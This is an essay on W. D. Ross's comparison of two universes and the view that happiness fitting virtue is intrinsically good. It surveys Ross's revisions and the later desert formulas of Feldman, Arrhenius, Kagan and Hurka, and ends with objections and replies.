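# Ross's two universes and the intrinsic value of desert

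## Ross's comparison of two universes

Desert is what a person deserves. Most people are glad when a kind person has a good life and uneasy when a cruel one does, and philosophers disagree about why. Some point to the effects, since rewards and penalties encourage good conduct. Others think it is good in itself that people get what they deserve. A short and much-discussed argument for this view comes from W. D. Ross (1877–1971), a Scottish philosopher and Aristotle scholar who spent most of his career at Oxford.

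In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) compared two imaginary universes with the same total amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In the first, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable. In the second, the reverse is true. Ross judged the first universe much better and expected few people to hesitate to agree. He concluded that happiness in proportion to virtue is good in itself, in addition to the goodness of the happiness and of the virtue.

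A thing is "good in itself", or has intrinsic value, if it is good apart from its effects. Money and medicine are good only because of their effects. G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) shaped much of the debate Ross joined, tested for intrinsic value by imagining a thing existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would still be good. Ross was sympathetic to Moore's way of drawing out judgements about goodness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010). His comparison of two universes applies Moore's test on the largest possible scale. Nothing lies outside a universe for it to affect, so a preference for one universe over the other cannot be a preference for its effects.

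### The argument in steps

Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. The matched universe and the reversed universe contain equal totals of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain.
2. The matched universe is intrinsically better.
3. If one universe is intrinsically better than another, they differ in something that itself has intrinsic value or disvalue.
4. These two universes differ only in who has the pleasure and who has the pain.
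5. So it is intrinsically good that the virtuous have the pleasure and the vicious the pain, or intrinsically bad that things are the other way round.

Ross stipulates that the two universes contain equal totals of virtue and vice, a detail that is easy to overlook. In ordinary life, a society that rewards decency probably gets more of it, and someone might prefer the matched universe for that reason alone. The stipulation removes this reason, because the matched universe has no more virtue than the reversed one. It also limits the kind of pleasure the happy villains can enjoy. Ross thought pleasure in cruelty bad because it is vicious, so villains who enjoyed their cruelty would add to the vice of the reversed universe. To keep the totals equal, we should picture them enjoying warm weather and good dinners.

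The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the judgement that the matched universe is better, which Ross did not prove. The "or" in the conclusion also matters, because a comparison shows only a difference in value. Someone who thought the matched universe neutral and the reversed one bad could accept every premise. Ross took the difference to show a positive good.

Two people, a saint and a villain, are enough to show the argument's force against other theories of value. In one universe, the saint has 10 units of pleasure and the villain has 10 units of pain, and in the other these are swapped. The last column counts the saint's virtue as +20 and the villain's vice as −20.

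| | Saint's pleasure | Villain's pleasure | Total pleasure | Total pleasure plus virtue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched universe | +10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed universe | −10 | +10 | 0 | 0 |

Hedonism, which *Utilitarian Ethics* lists as one of the two principles of standard utilitarianism, is the view that only pleasure has positive intrinsic value and only pain has negative intrinsic value. A hedonist compares only the pleasure column and so must call the universes equal. Adding virtue to the list of goods does not change this, as the last column shows, because the saint is just as virtuous in misery as in comfort. Suppose that the value of a universe is a × (sum of the v's) + b × (sum of the p's), where v is each person's virtue and p is each person's pleasure, with vice and pain as negative amounts. Swapping the p's between people changes neither sum, so the universes tie whatever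 the weights a and b are and however many people there are. To break the tie, a theory needs a term that depends on each person's virtue and pleasure together, and philosophers have since proposed several formulas for one.

The argument therefore applies well beyond hedonism. Among the British moral philosophers in Ross's tradition, Henry Sidgwick held that pleasure was the only intrinsic good, while the others, including Moore, accepted several, including knowledge and virtue, as Thomas Hurka describes in *Common Themes* (2014). Ross thought hedonism plainly false on other grounds and hardly needed the comparison to refute it. The comparison raises a further difficulty for anyone who values a universe by adding up the amounts of each good in it, however many goods they recognize.

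### A fourth good, and its uncertain rank

Ross ended up with four intrinsic goods: virtue, pleasure, the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous, and knowledge. He could find nothing intrinsically good that was not one of these or a combination of them. He called the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous "justice", a narrow use of the word that leaves out paying debts and making amends. Unlike the other three goods, which are states of mind, justice is a relation between someone's virtue and someone's pleasure, so nobody can feel it or possess it as they possess knowledge.

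One could try to do without the extra item by saying that pleasure is good only if the person deserves it. The villain's comforts in the reversed universe would then have no value, and the two universes would no longer be equally good. Ross came close to this view, since he described pleasure as good when it neither expresses a bad disposition nor is undeserved. On a strict definition, goodness that depends on a relation to something else, such as the virtue of the person pleased, is not intrinsic; on a looser definition it is. Hurka argues in *Value Theory* (2014) that the choice of definition makes no substantive difference, because any claim put in one vocabulary can also be put in the other. If that is right, whether to credit the value to the pleasure or to the relation is largely a matter of wording. But a theorist should not count the value in both, and Ross's text does not make clear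 that he avoided this.

Ross also ranked the goods, with virtue first, then knowledge, then pleasure. He placed virtue far above the others and held that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue. He thought knowledge as a bare condition of the intellect was no better than pleasure, but that it becomes better when it partly fulfils a desire for knowledge, which is a virtuous desire. He wrote of justice only that it is less valuable than virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests, as a plausible reading, that justice ranks between knowledge and pleasure.

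If justice, like pleasure, is infinitely less valuable than virtue, then a reversed universe, however miserable its virtuous people, would be better than a matched universe if it contained one more small act of kindness. The encyclopedia entry describes the parallel claim about pleasure as hard to believe, and recommends that Ross allow any good to outweigh any other in some circumstances, as he already did with duties.

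### From a good to a duty

The book is mainly about duties, which Ross calls "prima facie duties". A prima facie duty is a consideration that counts towards an act being right but that other considerations can outweigh. Suppose I have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and come upon an accident where I could help the victims. The promise gives me a prima facie duty to go on, and the victims' distress gives me one to stop. Here the distress is weightier, so my actual duty is to stop. The promise still counts, and Ross thought I should feel some compunction about breaking it and make it up to my friend.

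Ross's provisional list of prima facie duties includes justice as a separate entry. Where happiness is out of line with merit, or might become so, there is a prima facie duty "to upset or prevent such a distribution". He later includes this duty in a more general one. If something is intrinsically good, we have a prima facie duty to bring as much of it into existence as we can. Happiness in proportion to virtue is intrinsically good, so the duty of justice is part of the general duty to produce good, which we owe to everyone alike. He treats self-improvement the same way, which leaves five basic duties: keeping promises, making reparation, showing gratitude, doing good and not doing harm. The comparison of the two universes supports this shorter list, because justice would have to be listed separately again if the fit between happiness and virtue were not itself a good.

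Ross did not keep to the arrangement. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, the chapter that contains the list, Ross (1930) imagined a very good man, A, and a very bad man, B, and asked whether it would be self-evidently right to produce 1,001 units of good for B instead of 1,000 for A. He answered "Surely not", because the duty of justice is stronger than so slight a difference in the totals. He meant the case to show that the right act need not be the one that produces the most good. But if fit is a good, it must be counted too, and helping A may well produce the most good. The case works as Ross intended only if justice is a duty and not a good. That had been his view in his earlier writings, and in 1930 he seems to have been partway between the two views.

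### Kant and Moore

The idea that happiness ought to follow virtue is much older than Ross. Immanuel Kant began the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) by remarking that an impartial spectator could take no delight in the unbroken prosperity of someone without a good will. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he held that virtue is the supreme good, but that the complete good also requires happiness in exact proportion to virtue. He then argued that we must suppose a God who can secure this proportion. Ross's argument needed only the judgement that the proportion would be good if it existed, and he did not go on to infer a God from it.

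Moore supplied the concept of an organic unity, a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. One of his examples is punishment. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he considered a whole made up of two evils, wickedness and pain. He saw no reason to think such a whole is ever positively good, but he allowed that it might be less bad than either evil alone. If the villain's wickedness has a value of −20 and the pain of punishment −10, the two add up to −30. On Moore's suggestion, the whole might instead have a value of, say, −8. Adding pain to wickedness would then improve matters by 12 units, even though the pain is bad in itself.

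Ross's matched universe has the same structure as Moore's example, since its extra value lies in a combination and not in any of the ingredients. Ross went further than Moore by including the virtuous as well as the wicked and by counting the combination as a separate good. Moore's example is more cautious, and it shows that someone can think deserved suffering is better than undeserved comfort for the wicked without thinking the suffering is good.

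### The revision of 1939

Ross returned to the subject in *The Nature of Goodness*, a chapter of his *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), and changed his mind about what kind of goodness justice has. The case of pleasure troubled him. We admire a brave act or a fine piece of reasoning and think better of the person who produced it, but we do not admire anyone for feeling pleasure. Ross now also thought that we feel no duty to get pleasure for ourselves, which is strange if pleasure is good in the way that courage is.

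Ross therefore separated two senses of "good". Virtue and intellectual activity are worthy objects of *admiration*, and their goodness is a quality in them. The innocent pleasures of other people are worthy objects of *satisfaction*, meaning that it is right for an observer to be pleased by them. Ross put justice in this second class. Borrowing a phrase from the German philosopher Nicolai Hartmann, he called it a "situational good", one that lies in the relations between individuals and not in any of the individuals themselves.

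The change also removed the old ranking. In 1930 Ross had put virtue and pleasure on a single scale, with virtue starting above the point where pleasure stops. He now saw that this was impossible, because enough pleasure for enough people would then eventually equal a small amount of virtue, and he could not believe that it would. If the two are good in different senses, we don't have to ask how much pleasure equals how much virtue. The same should hold for justice and virtue, which would also remove the puzzle about how far below virtue justice stands.

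The chapter's further argument about justice may be better than anything in the 1930 book. Ross asked whether the fit between virtue and happiness is good only because we have a duty to bring it about. He thought this was true of keeping promises, since a decent onlooker is pleased to see a promise kept *because* the promiser was bound to keep it. But a good man "will take satisfaction in the happiness of the virtuous", and be sorry at their unhappiness, even when he believes that natural laws brought it about rather than anyone's action. Nature has no duties, so his satisfaction cannot depend on the thought that someone did their duty. The duty to bring about the fit therefore follows from its goodness, as the argument from the two universes requires.

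However, the example covers only half of the original comparison. Ross described the good man's feelings about the virtuous but did not add that the good man would be pleased to see natural laws make the vicious miserable. Many readers who are pleased when a kind person has good luck will be much less sure about being pleased when a cruel person gets cancer.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Ross revised his 1939 view in a later commentary on Kant. He went back to treating all such goodness as intrinsic, and he counted three intrinsic goods instead of four.

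### Convictions as data

Through all these changes Ross relied on one kind of evidence, what people think when they reflect. He contrasted ethics with natural science, where scientists can check common opinion against observation. In ethics there is nothing further to check it against, because we have no access to facts about goodness except by thinking about them. The convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" are therefore the data, and a conflict with them counts against a theory, however simple it is. He regarded the most basic of these convictions as knowledge that, like the axioms of arithmetic, needs no proof and cannot be proved.

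Ross regarded what nearly everyone would say about the two universes as an observation, so he thought a hedonist who called the universes equal was like a physicist whose theory contradicts the instrument readings. He accepted that some moral convictions are illusory, as some sense-perceptions are, but he would give one up only when it clashed with others that "stand better the test of reflection". A hedonist who wants to reform common moral opinion will reply that a theory may sometimes correct it.

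Ross also allowed that research into the history of moral beliefs might show some of our strongest feelings of repulsion to be relics of old systems of taboo. He had other feelings in mind, but a critic who traced the preference for the matched universe to a similar source, such as an inherited taste for revenge, would be using a kind of argument that Ross allowed.

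## Measuring the value of getting what one deserves

Ross held that happiness in proportion to virtue is good, but he never said how good. Comparing his two universes does not require an answer, because everyone in the matched universe gets what they deserve and everyone in the reversed universe gets the opposite. Most cases fall in between. One person gets half of what they deserve, another gets twice what they deserve, and sometimes one person has to get less than they deserve so that another does not. Since the 1990s, several philosophers have proposed formulas and graphs to assign values to such cases.

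### Feldman's adjusted pleasures

The American philosopher Fred Feldman is a utilitarian who took seriously the complaint that utilitarianism ignores justice. *Adjusting utility for justice* (Feldman 1997, first published in 1995) describes a world divided into Haves and Have Nots. The Haves have always lived pleasantly on goods they stole from the Have Nots, whom they treat cruelly. The Have Nots are decent people who have never enjoyed anything. Suppose you have some extra goods that would bring the same pleasure to either group. A utilitarian who only adds up pleasure has no reason to give them to the Have Nots rather than the Haves.

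Feldman's remedy, which he calls justicism, makes the value of each pleasure or pain depend on how much the person receives and how much they deserve. He counts virtue as only one source of desert, alongside past suffering, effort and rights. Gustaf Arrhenius's *Desert as Fit* lists the six principles that govern how value is adjusted for desert.

| What the person deserves | Value of their pleasure | Value of their pain |
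|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Better than usual | Worse than usual |
| Pain | Less good than usual | Less bad than usual |
| Neither | As usual | As usual |

These principles are enough to give Ross's two universes different values. In the matched universe, the saint's 10 units of pleasure count for more than 10 (Feldman values 10 deserved units at 20) and the villain's 10 units of pain count for less than 10, so the total is above zero. In the reversed universe, the saint's pain counts for more and the villain's pleasure for less, so the total is below zero.

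Some of Feldman's other figures do not follow from the principles, however. He holds that if a person deserves 100 units of pleasure and receives only 1, the life is worth −49. By the first principle, such high desert should have made the single unit worth more than 1. Ingmar Persson, in *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values* (1997), attributed the problem to two different ideas. On the merit-idea, the more deserving you are, the more your pleasure counts. On the fit-idea, the value depends on how closely your pleasure matches what you deserve. If someone receives 1 unit and what they deserve rises from 1 to 100, the value of the life should go up on the merit-idea. On Feldman's figures it drops from 2 to −49, which makes sense only on the fit-idea. Persson thought that neither idea was adequate, nor a combination of them, partly because justice involves comparing people with one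 another.

### Very large populations

Feldman applied the fit-idea to a puzzle that the British philosopher Derek Parfit raised in 1984. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains, if the value of a world is its total well-being, then any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives is worse than some far larger population whose lives are only just worth living. For example, ten billion people with 100 units of well-being each have a trillion units in total, while a billion billion people with 1 unit each have a million times as many.

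In *Justice, Desert, and the Repugnant Conclusion* (1995), Feldman proposed that everyone starts out deserving 100 units of pleasure for being a person. Each life in the smaller population is then worth 200, and each life in the larger one is worth −49. The world with the larger population is therefore terrible, and adding more people makes it worse. Feldman considered another world whose one inhabitant enjoys slightly more than a billion billion units. On his theory, pleasure beyond what a person deserves adds less and less value, so he guessed that this world might be worth only about 1,000.

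On this solution, lives worth living can make the world worse. Feldman denied that this is a reason to kill anyone, since a person who deserves 100 and has 1 would then get even less. But the theory implies that, other things being equal, it would have been better if such people had never existed. In *Explaining the Geometry of Desert*, Neil Feit and Stephen Kershnar accept a similar result. They rank a world whose only inhabitant deserves 20 units and gets 1 below a world whose only inhabitant deserves nothing and gets nothing. They add that the first world is still better *for* its inhabitant, and they think people who resist the ranking have confused a world's value for its inhabitant with its overall value.

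The solution also depends heavily on the figure of 100. If a billion billion people each deserved 1 unit and got it, every life would be worth 2 and the huge population would again have the greater total value. Feldman replied by asking how people could come to deserve so little. Perhaps they have already enjoyed 99 of the units due to them, in which case their world is splendid. Or perhaps they have been cruel, in which case their victims' suffering counts against the world. He modelled this with a small game in which a player who inflicts 198 units of pain on a deserving person loses 99 units of desert and reduces the world's value by 396 units. The rules also raise the victim's desert by 198, which helps Feldman's case in a way he did not point out, because people would deserve more on average after a round in which everyone was cruel.

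His reply does not cover creatures that never deserved 100 units. Feit and Kershnar imagine a vast number of them, perhaps not persons, each of which deserves and gets a tiny amount of well-being. To avoid ranking this world above one with ten billion flourishing people, they suggest that each additional life adds less value than the one before. That may work, but it relies on the diminishing value of additional lives rather than on desert. In *Feldman's Desert-Adjusted Utilitarianism and Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2003) concluded that it is unclear whether justicism avoids Parfit's conclusion, and that justicism is unconvincing as a theory of population.

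### Adding fit to pleasure

Arrhenius thought the fit-idea might do better as a theory of how to distribute pleasure. He gives each life two values and adds them:

value of a life = p + DV(p, d)

Here p is the pleasure a person receives and d is the pleasure they deserve, with pain as a negative amount in both. DV is the desert value. The value of a world is the sum of the values of the lives in it. Arrhenius does not choose a formula for DV but sets two conditions on it:

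1. Of two people who deserve the same amount, the one whose pleasure is closer to that amount has the higher DV. If one is above it and the other is below it by an equal distance, their DVs are equal.
2. A step of a given size towards the deserved amount adds more DV the further away the person starts. If someone deserves 10, moving from 3 to 4 adds more than moving from 4 to 5.

The simplest formula to try is DV = −|p − d|, where |p − d| is the size of the difference between p and d. For example, a saint might deserve 10 and a villain −10.

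| | p | d | DV | Value of the life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched: saint | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Matched: villain | −10 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| **Matched universe** | **0** | | **0** | **0** |
| Reversed: saint | −10 | 10 | −20 | −30 |
| Reversed: villain | 10 | −10 | −20 | −10 |
| **Reversed universe** | **0** | | **−40** | **−40** |

The whole difference of 40 comes from misfit. Under this formula, perfect fit avoids a loss but adds no value. If we added 10 to every DV, the universes would score 20 and −20, still 40 apart, and fit would be a positive good, as Ross believed.

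In the matched universe the villain's pain still counts as −10, although he fully deserves it. Thomas Hurka, whom Arrhenius quotes, thinks this is a reason to keep the two values separate. If desert turned the villain's pain into something good, we should respond to it with pure pleasure. Hurka thinks it is more fitting to feel both satisfaction that justice is done and pain at the infliction of pain. Arrhenius finds the argument suggestive but not decisive. Feldman could reply that we can regret the pain because it is still bad *for the villain*.

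The simple formula meets only the first of the two conditions. Suppose two people each deserve 10 units and there are 10 to share. The DVs add up to −10 whether one person takes everything or each takes 5. Squaring the gap removes the tie. With DV = −(p − d)²/20, Ross's universes still score 0 and −40, but the unequal division now scores −5 and the equal one −2.5. Arrhenius proves that any formula that meets both conditions makes equal shares best among equally deserving people, however much there is to share. This gives a reason to share equally without counting equality as a separate value. Malcai and Segev describe a more general "monistic" view, on which values such as equality merely derive from desert.

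Feldman's theory does not imply that equally deserving people had better share a scarce good equally, as Erik Carlson showed in *Consequentialism, Distribution and Desert* (1997). Suppose two people each deserve 100 units and there are only 100 to share. Feldman values a life with 100 units at 200 and a life with none at −50, so giving everything to one person is worth 150. Carlson read Feldman's graph as valuing a life with 50 units at about 60, which makes equal shares worth only about 120. On another reading, a life with 50 units is worth 75, and the two divisions tie.

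Comparing people who deserve different amounts is harder. Arrhenius (2007), in *Meritarian Axiologies and Distributive Justice*, considered a person who deserves 20 units and has 10. If DV depends only on the gap between what people deserve and what they have, we could improve the world by making this person less virtuous until they deserved only 10. He called the problem "quite shattering". Ross would have had an answer, because he counted virtue as a great good in its own right and its loss would outweigh the better fit, but Arrhenius's formula has no term for virtue.

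One might measure fit by proportions instead of gaps. Someone with 1 of the 2 units they deserve has half, while someone with 99 of 100 has nearly everything, so a spare unit should go to the first. But this measure is undefined for people who deserve nothing, since we cannot divide by zero. If two people deserve 8 and 4 units and there are 6 to share, equal gaps give them 5 and 1, while equal proportions give them 4 and 2. Arrhenius leaves such cases open and applies his conditions only to people who deserve the same. He also points out that nobody has shown how to measure desert on a scale where "twice as deserving" has a definite meaning. This problem affects everyone in the debate who puts numbers on desert.

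### The shape of the curve

Shelly Kagan of Yale approaches the subject through graphs. In the lecture *The Geometry of Desert*, Kagan (2005) described a factory explosion that injures two workers, Amos and Boris, when there is only enough painkiller for one. If Boris caused the explosion through carelessness, most people would give the painkiller to Amos. We could capture this with a multiplier that counts each unit of well-being fully for Amos but as only 0.8 for Boris. People Kagan calls moderates think nobody deserves to suffer, so they never let the multiplier fall below zero. Retributivists, who think sufficiently vicious people do deserve to suffer, allow it to be negative.

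A multiplier gives a straight line on a graph, which has no highest point. With a multiplier of −0.3, every extra unit of a villain's suffering would improve matters by 0.3, without limit. Kagan's book *The Geometry of Desert* (2012) replaces the lines with "desert mountains". The horizontal axis shows a person's happiness, and the vertical axis shows how good it is, in terms of desert alone, that they have that much. Each mountain peaks at the amount the person deserves, and more virtuous people have peaks further to the right.

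Hurka, in *Desert*, draws similar curves and adds the condition that the best way to divide a fixed amount of pleasure is always in proportion to virtue. It follows that the curve for someone twice as virtuous peaks twice as far out and twice as high. Hurka finds this attractive in itself, since it seems better to give a saint the reward they deserve than to give a slightly virtuous person theirs. He also holds that giving virtuous people no reward is a positive evil, which is greater the more virtuous they are.

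For anyone who deserves something, one formula with these features is DV = |d|/2 − (p − d)²/|d|. A person who deserves 10 gets a DV of 5 for receiving it and −5 for receiving nothing, while a person who deserves 20 gets 10 and −10. If 6 units are available for two people who deserve 8 and 4, the best division gives them 4 and 2 respectively. The formula also illustrates Hurka's point that the same punishment can be good when one offender receives it and evil when another does, because it falls so far short of what the second deserves. Four units of pain have a DV of 1.4 for a villain who deserves 10 and −2.8 for one who deserves 20.

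Kagan leaves the height of the peaks open, though he expects most people to prefer equal heights. Hurka found this surprising in his review, *The Geometry of Desert, by Shelly Kagan*. He suggested that if you could give only one person the happiness they deserve, it would be better to choose Nelson Mandela than someone barely virtuous. Kagan is drawn to rounded slopes that flatten near the peak, which he calls "curved desert". This is close to Arrhenius's second condition, because a unit of happiness then does more good when it goes to someone far below their peak than to someone near it.

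Kagan and Hurka disagree more sharply about whether it is worse to get too much or too little. Kagan thinks too little is worse for the very virtuous, and too much is worse for the slightly virtuous. For the vicious, he thinks too little suffering is worse than too much, and for the very vicious, suffering more than they deserve is hardly bad at all. He calls this pattern "bell motion" because the mountain-shaped graph of value swings like a bell as we go from saints to villains. Hurka expects many readers to say the opposite about the vicious, that punishing a bad person too much is a greater injustice than punishing them too little.

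Kagan could reply that such readers are reacting to the badness of suffering and not to injustice. Arrhenius's additive formula shows how this might work. Suppose a villain deserves −10, and let DV be −|p − d|. If he gets −15, his life is worth −15 − 5 = −20, and if he gets −5, it is worth −5 − 5 = −10. The excessive punishment is worse even though DV is −5 in both cases. Hurka thinks many people will still hold that it is worse *as a matter of justice*, and this calculation cannot show that they are wrong.

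### Comparative desert

So far each person's desert value has depended only on what that person deserves and receives, which is noncomparative desert. Comparative desert concerns how what people receive compares, given what each deserves. If you and I are equally virtuous and you are happier than I am, something may be amiss even if neither of us has less than we deserve. On the traditional account, which goes back to Aristotle, people's shares should be proportional to their merits.

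Kagan raises several cases against equal ratios. Suppose A is twice as virtuous as B, and B is in 10 units of pain that nobody can relieve. Equal ratios seem to require 20 units of pain for A, which is absurd. If A instead has no virtue, deserves nothing and has nothing, the ratio seems right whether virtuous B has 10 units of happiness or a million. Kagan also asks whether a virtuous person must be less happy than they deserve if a vicious person suffers less than they deserve.

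Kagan's alternative uses the desert mountains to measure how far each person is below their peak on the vertical axis. He calls this distance the "Y gap", and on his view it should be the same for everyone. If A's actual happiness has 5 units less desert value than A's peak, then B should also be 5 units below B's peak. Kagan (2012) says in *Similar Offense* that comparative desert is fully satisfied when the offence against noncomparative desert is the same for everyone. In the case of the unrelievable pain, A should be worse off than A deserves, but need not suffer twice as much as B.

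Hurka thinks we can keep the ratio view if we also say which division is *worst*. He plots A's pleasure against B's and draws a line from zero through all the divisions with the right ratio, each of which has a comparative value of, say, 5. The line in the opposite direction contains the worst divisions, at −10, and the values of all other divisions fall in between, depending on their angle. Twice the pain for the person who is twice as virtuous lies on the worst line, so it counts as bad on the ratio view. For Ross's saint and villain, the matched universe lies on the best line and the reversed universe on the worst.

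In his review, Hurka also suggests that the ratio view need not give an ideal division between a virtuous person and a vicious one, since it is not obvious that we should proportion Mandela's happiness to Idi Amin's suffering. Neither reply covers the case of B, who has no virtue. Hurka can explain what is wrong with B having a million units by appealing to noncomparative desert, which he thinks a complete theory needs anyway.

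The Y gap has odd results too. Suppose B is five times as virtuous as A, with a peak five times as high, and that A deserves 10 units of happiness and B deserves 50. If A has only 5, then on straight slopes an equal loss for B leaves B with 45, or 90% of what B deserves. B should then have nine times as much happiness as A, despite being only five times as virtuous. Equal gaps also imply that there is something good about two equally virtuous people being in equally intense pain. Even when the total happiness is fixed, Kagan's comparative and noncomparative principles can favour different divisions, whereas Hurka's always agree. Hurka does not regard any of these objections as decisive.

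### Levelling down

Hurka's two principles lead to different judgments when the total amount of pleasure can change. Suppose two equally virtuous people both have less pleasure than they deserve, and one has more than the other. Reducing the happier person's pleasure to the other's level only makes the situation worse in terms of noncomparative desert. Hurka thinks many of us will still see an improvement in one respect, because the disproportion is gone.

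Feit and Kershnar reject comparative desert. They imagine two saints, Sebastian and Thomas, who each deserve 20 units of well-being and live on separate desert islands. Sebastian has 8 units and Thomas has 4. Then Sebastian loses part of a hand to an infection and drops to 4. Hurka can agree that this is bad overall, while holding that the new equality makes it slightly less bad. But that implies the loss would be slightly worse if Thomas had never existed, and Feit and Kershnar do not think it would be. The example is persuasive about two strangers who know nothing of each other, but less so about cases where someone decides how much each person gets.

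Arrhenius grants that levelling down may seem better in one respect, but doubts that this ever changes which outcome is better overall. He offers a dilemma. If raising a person's well-being always makes their life more valuable, whatever they deserve, then levelling down is always worse overall and comparative desert adds nothing. Retributivists will reject that assumption, but comparative desert has an implication they will not welcome. Suppose one of two equally guilty criminals is living in luxury in the Caribbean and the other has received a slightly lenient sentence. Comparative desert would give retributivists a reason to release the second criminal and send him to the Caribbean with a million dollars.

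The first half of the dilemma covers less than Arrhenius suggests. His assumption settles cases where someone gains and nobody loses, but many choices leave someone worse off. Suppose two people each deserve 10 units, and we can give them either 4 each or 9 to one and 2 to the other. The second option has a larger total, but one person does worse under it, so the assumption does not rank the two options. A comparative principle could still make 4 each the better option.

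## Objections to the argument and replies

Feldman, Kagan and Hurka disagree about how to measure the fit between what people deserve and what they get, but all three accept that this fit has value. Their critics doubt that preferring the universe in which the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable shows that it does. Some explain the preference without appealing to desert, some share it but draw a weaker conclusion than Ross did, and others distrust it altogether.

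### Other explanations of the preference

People who prefer the matched universe may be reacting to details they have added, such as villains who gloat or a society in which people learn that cruelty is rewarded. Ross's equal totals of virtue and vice exclude both, but readers may still imagine them. A simpler example leaves less room for this. Suppose a saint and a villain each live alone on distant planets, unaware of each other. It is the last day of both their lives, and nobody will ever learn how they spent it. By chance, one planet has sunshine and the other has freezing rain. Many people will still hope that the saint has the sunshine. If they care less about this than about Ross's universes, gloating or incentives probably account for part of their original preference.

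Unpaid debts may also account for some of the preference for the universe in which the virtuous are happy. In the reversed universe, we may imagine that the vicious are happy at the expense of the virtuous, as Feldman's Haves are. They would then owe compensation, which Ross treated as a separate duty. Critics of Kagan similarly think that factors other than desert better explain his cases. In the factory explosion, Boris could have avoided the harm by taking care and Amos could not, so it seems fair that Boris should go without the painkiller, even if he is otherwise as good a man as Amos. To test how much depends on character, we can suppose that lightning caused the explosion and that Boris is merely less kind than Amos. Many people's preference for Amos will then be much weaker. The two planets pass this test more easily, because neither person has taken anything from the other.

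### Whether the villain's suffering is good

Changing the reversed universe into the matched one makes the saint happy and also makes the villain miserable. Someone can welcome the change as a whole while regretting the second half of it. Suppose the saint's pleasure and pain count double and the villain's count once:

- Matched universe: 2 × 10 − 10 = +10
- Reversed universe: 2 × (−10) + 10 = −10

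On this view, the matched universe, where the saint is happy and the villain suffers, is better by 20. The saint's gain adds 40 and the villain's loss subtracts 20, so pain is bad whoever has it. The best outcome would be for both to be happy, which scores 30. Moderates, Kagan's term for people who think nobody deserves to suffer, could accept all of this.

On the fit-idea, too, the matched universe can be better even if the villain's suffering improves nothing. Suppose a life is worth p − k|p − d|, where p is the pleasure a person receives, d is the pleasure he deserves (with pain counted as negative), and k is the weight of a unit of misfit compared with a unit of pleasure. The saint deserves 10 and the villain −10, as before. The matched universe is then worth 0 and the reversed universe −40k, so the matched universe is better whenever k is above zero. Now consider only the villain. With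 neither pleasure nor pain, his life is worth −10k. With the 10 units of pain he deserves, it is worth −10. His suffering therefore improves matters only if k is greater than 1.

| Saint's pleasure | Villain's pleasure | Total value if k = 0.5 | Total value if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | −10 (matched) | 0 | 0 |
| −10 | +10 (reversed) | −20 | −80 |
| +10 | 0 | 5 | −10 |
| +10 | +10 | 10 | −20 |

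The matched universe is the best of the four outcomes when k is 2, but only the third best when k is 0.5, behind two outcomes in which the villain does not suffer at all. We cannot use Ross's comparison to decide between these values of k, because the matched universe is better than the reversed one under both.

If we square the gap, a life is worth p − (p − d)²/20. The villain's life is then worth −10 whether he suffers the 10 units he deserves or enjoys 10 units, and −5 if he has neither. For a worse villain who deserves 30 units of pain, the best amount is 20. Beyond that point, the extra pain does more harm than the closer fit does good. Moore had noticed this possibility in *The Ideal*. He thought that adding pain to wickedness always makes things better "as a whole", by which he meant the value of the combination. But if the pain is too intense, it may not make things better "on the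 whole", once we count the pain itself.

In *The Ethics of Punishment* (1929), Ross found it clear that a universe with happiness in proportion to merit is better than one in which the bad are happy and the good are miserable. Yet he had "no clear conviction" that vice punished is in itself better than vice unpunished, though he allowed that it might be a lesser evil. One of his reasons was that punishment responds to a single offence, while merit depends on a person's whole character. A criminal may already have had a harder life than people who break no law, so punishing him could make the fit between suffering and guilt worse. This reason does not apply to a thoroughly wicked person who has always been comfortable. Even in that case, Ross could consistently prefer the first universe without accepting that punishment is good in itself, if k lies between 0 and 1.

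Retributivists cannot close the gap by finding a better pair of universes. If total pleasure stays the same, any loss for the villain must come with a gain for someone else, so at least two lives change. If only the villain's life changes, the total changes too, and the ordinary badness of pain enters the comparison. Retributivists can instead consider the villain by himself and judge it better that he suffer than that he be comfortable. Many people judge this about the worst criminals, but it is a further judgement, and Ross himself was not sure of it.

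We can also turn the reversed universe into a matched one by swapping people's characters and leaving their pleasure and pain unchanged. The happy villain becomes a saint, and the miserable saint becomes a villain. If only totals and fit matter, this change is as good as swapping their pleasure and pain, but corrupting a miserable person is an odd way to improve a universe. Ross cannot reply that virtue is too valuable to lose, because the total amount of virtue stays the same. His best reply is probably that the change seems odd because we would wrong someone by making it, not because the resulting universe is any worse than the other matched one.

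### Virtue, welfare and equality

Some philosophers think that being virtuous in itself makes a person's own life go better. If happiness and virtue each add 10 units to a person's welfare, and misery and vice each subtract 10, then in the matched universe the saint's welfare is 20 and the villain's is −20. In the reversed universe, both are at 0. If virtue and vice count for 20 units instead, the totals are 30 and −30 in the matched universe and 10 and −10 in the reversed one, so the matched universe is still more unequal. Anyone who values equality of welfare therefore has a reason to prefer the reversed universe.

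The objection fails if virtue is not part of welfare, because each universe then has one person at 10 and one at −10. Sidgwick would have given this reply. *Sidgwick on Virtue* (Shaver 2008) explains that he valued virtue as an end only for the feelings or consciousness associated with it. Ross, like most of Sidgwick's successors, could not accept this view, since he thought virtue the most important good. But he could say that virtue is good without being good *for* the virtuous person. For example, we can admire a soldier's courage without thinking that the soldier was lucky to have it.

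Feit and Kershnar mention in *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* that Kagan uses the idea of fit to support the view that equality is not intrinsically valuable. On this view, equal shares would matter only between equally deserving people, and a saint and a villain are not equally deserving.

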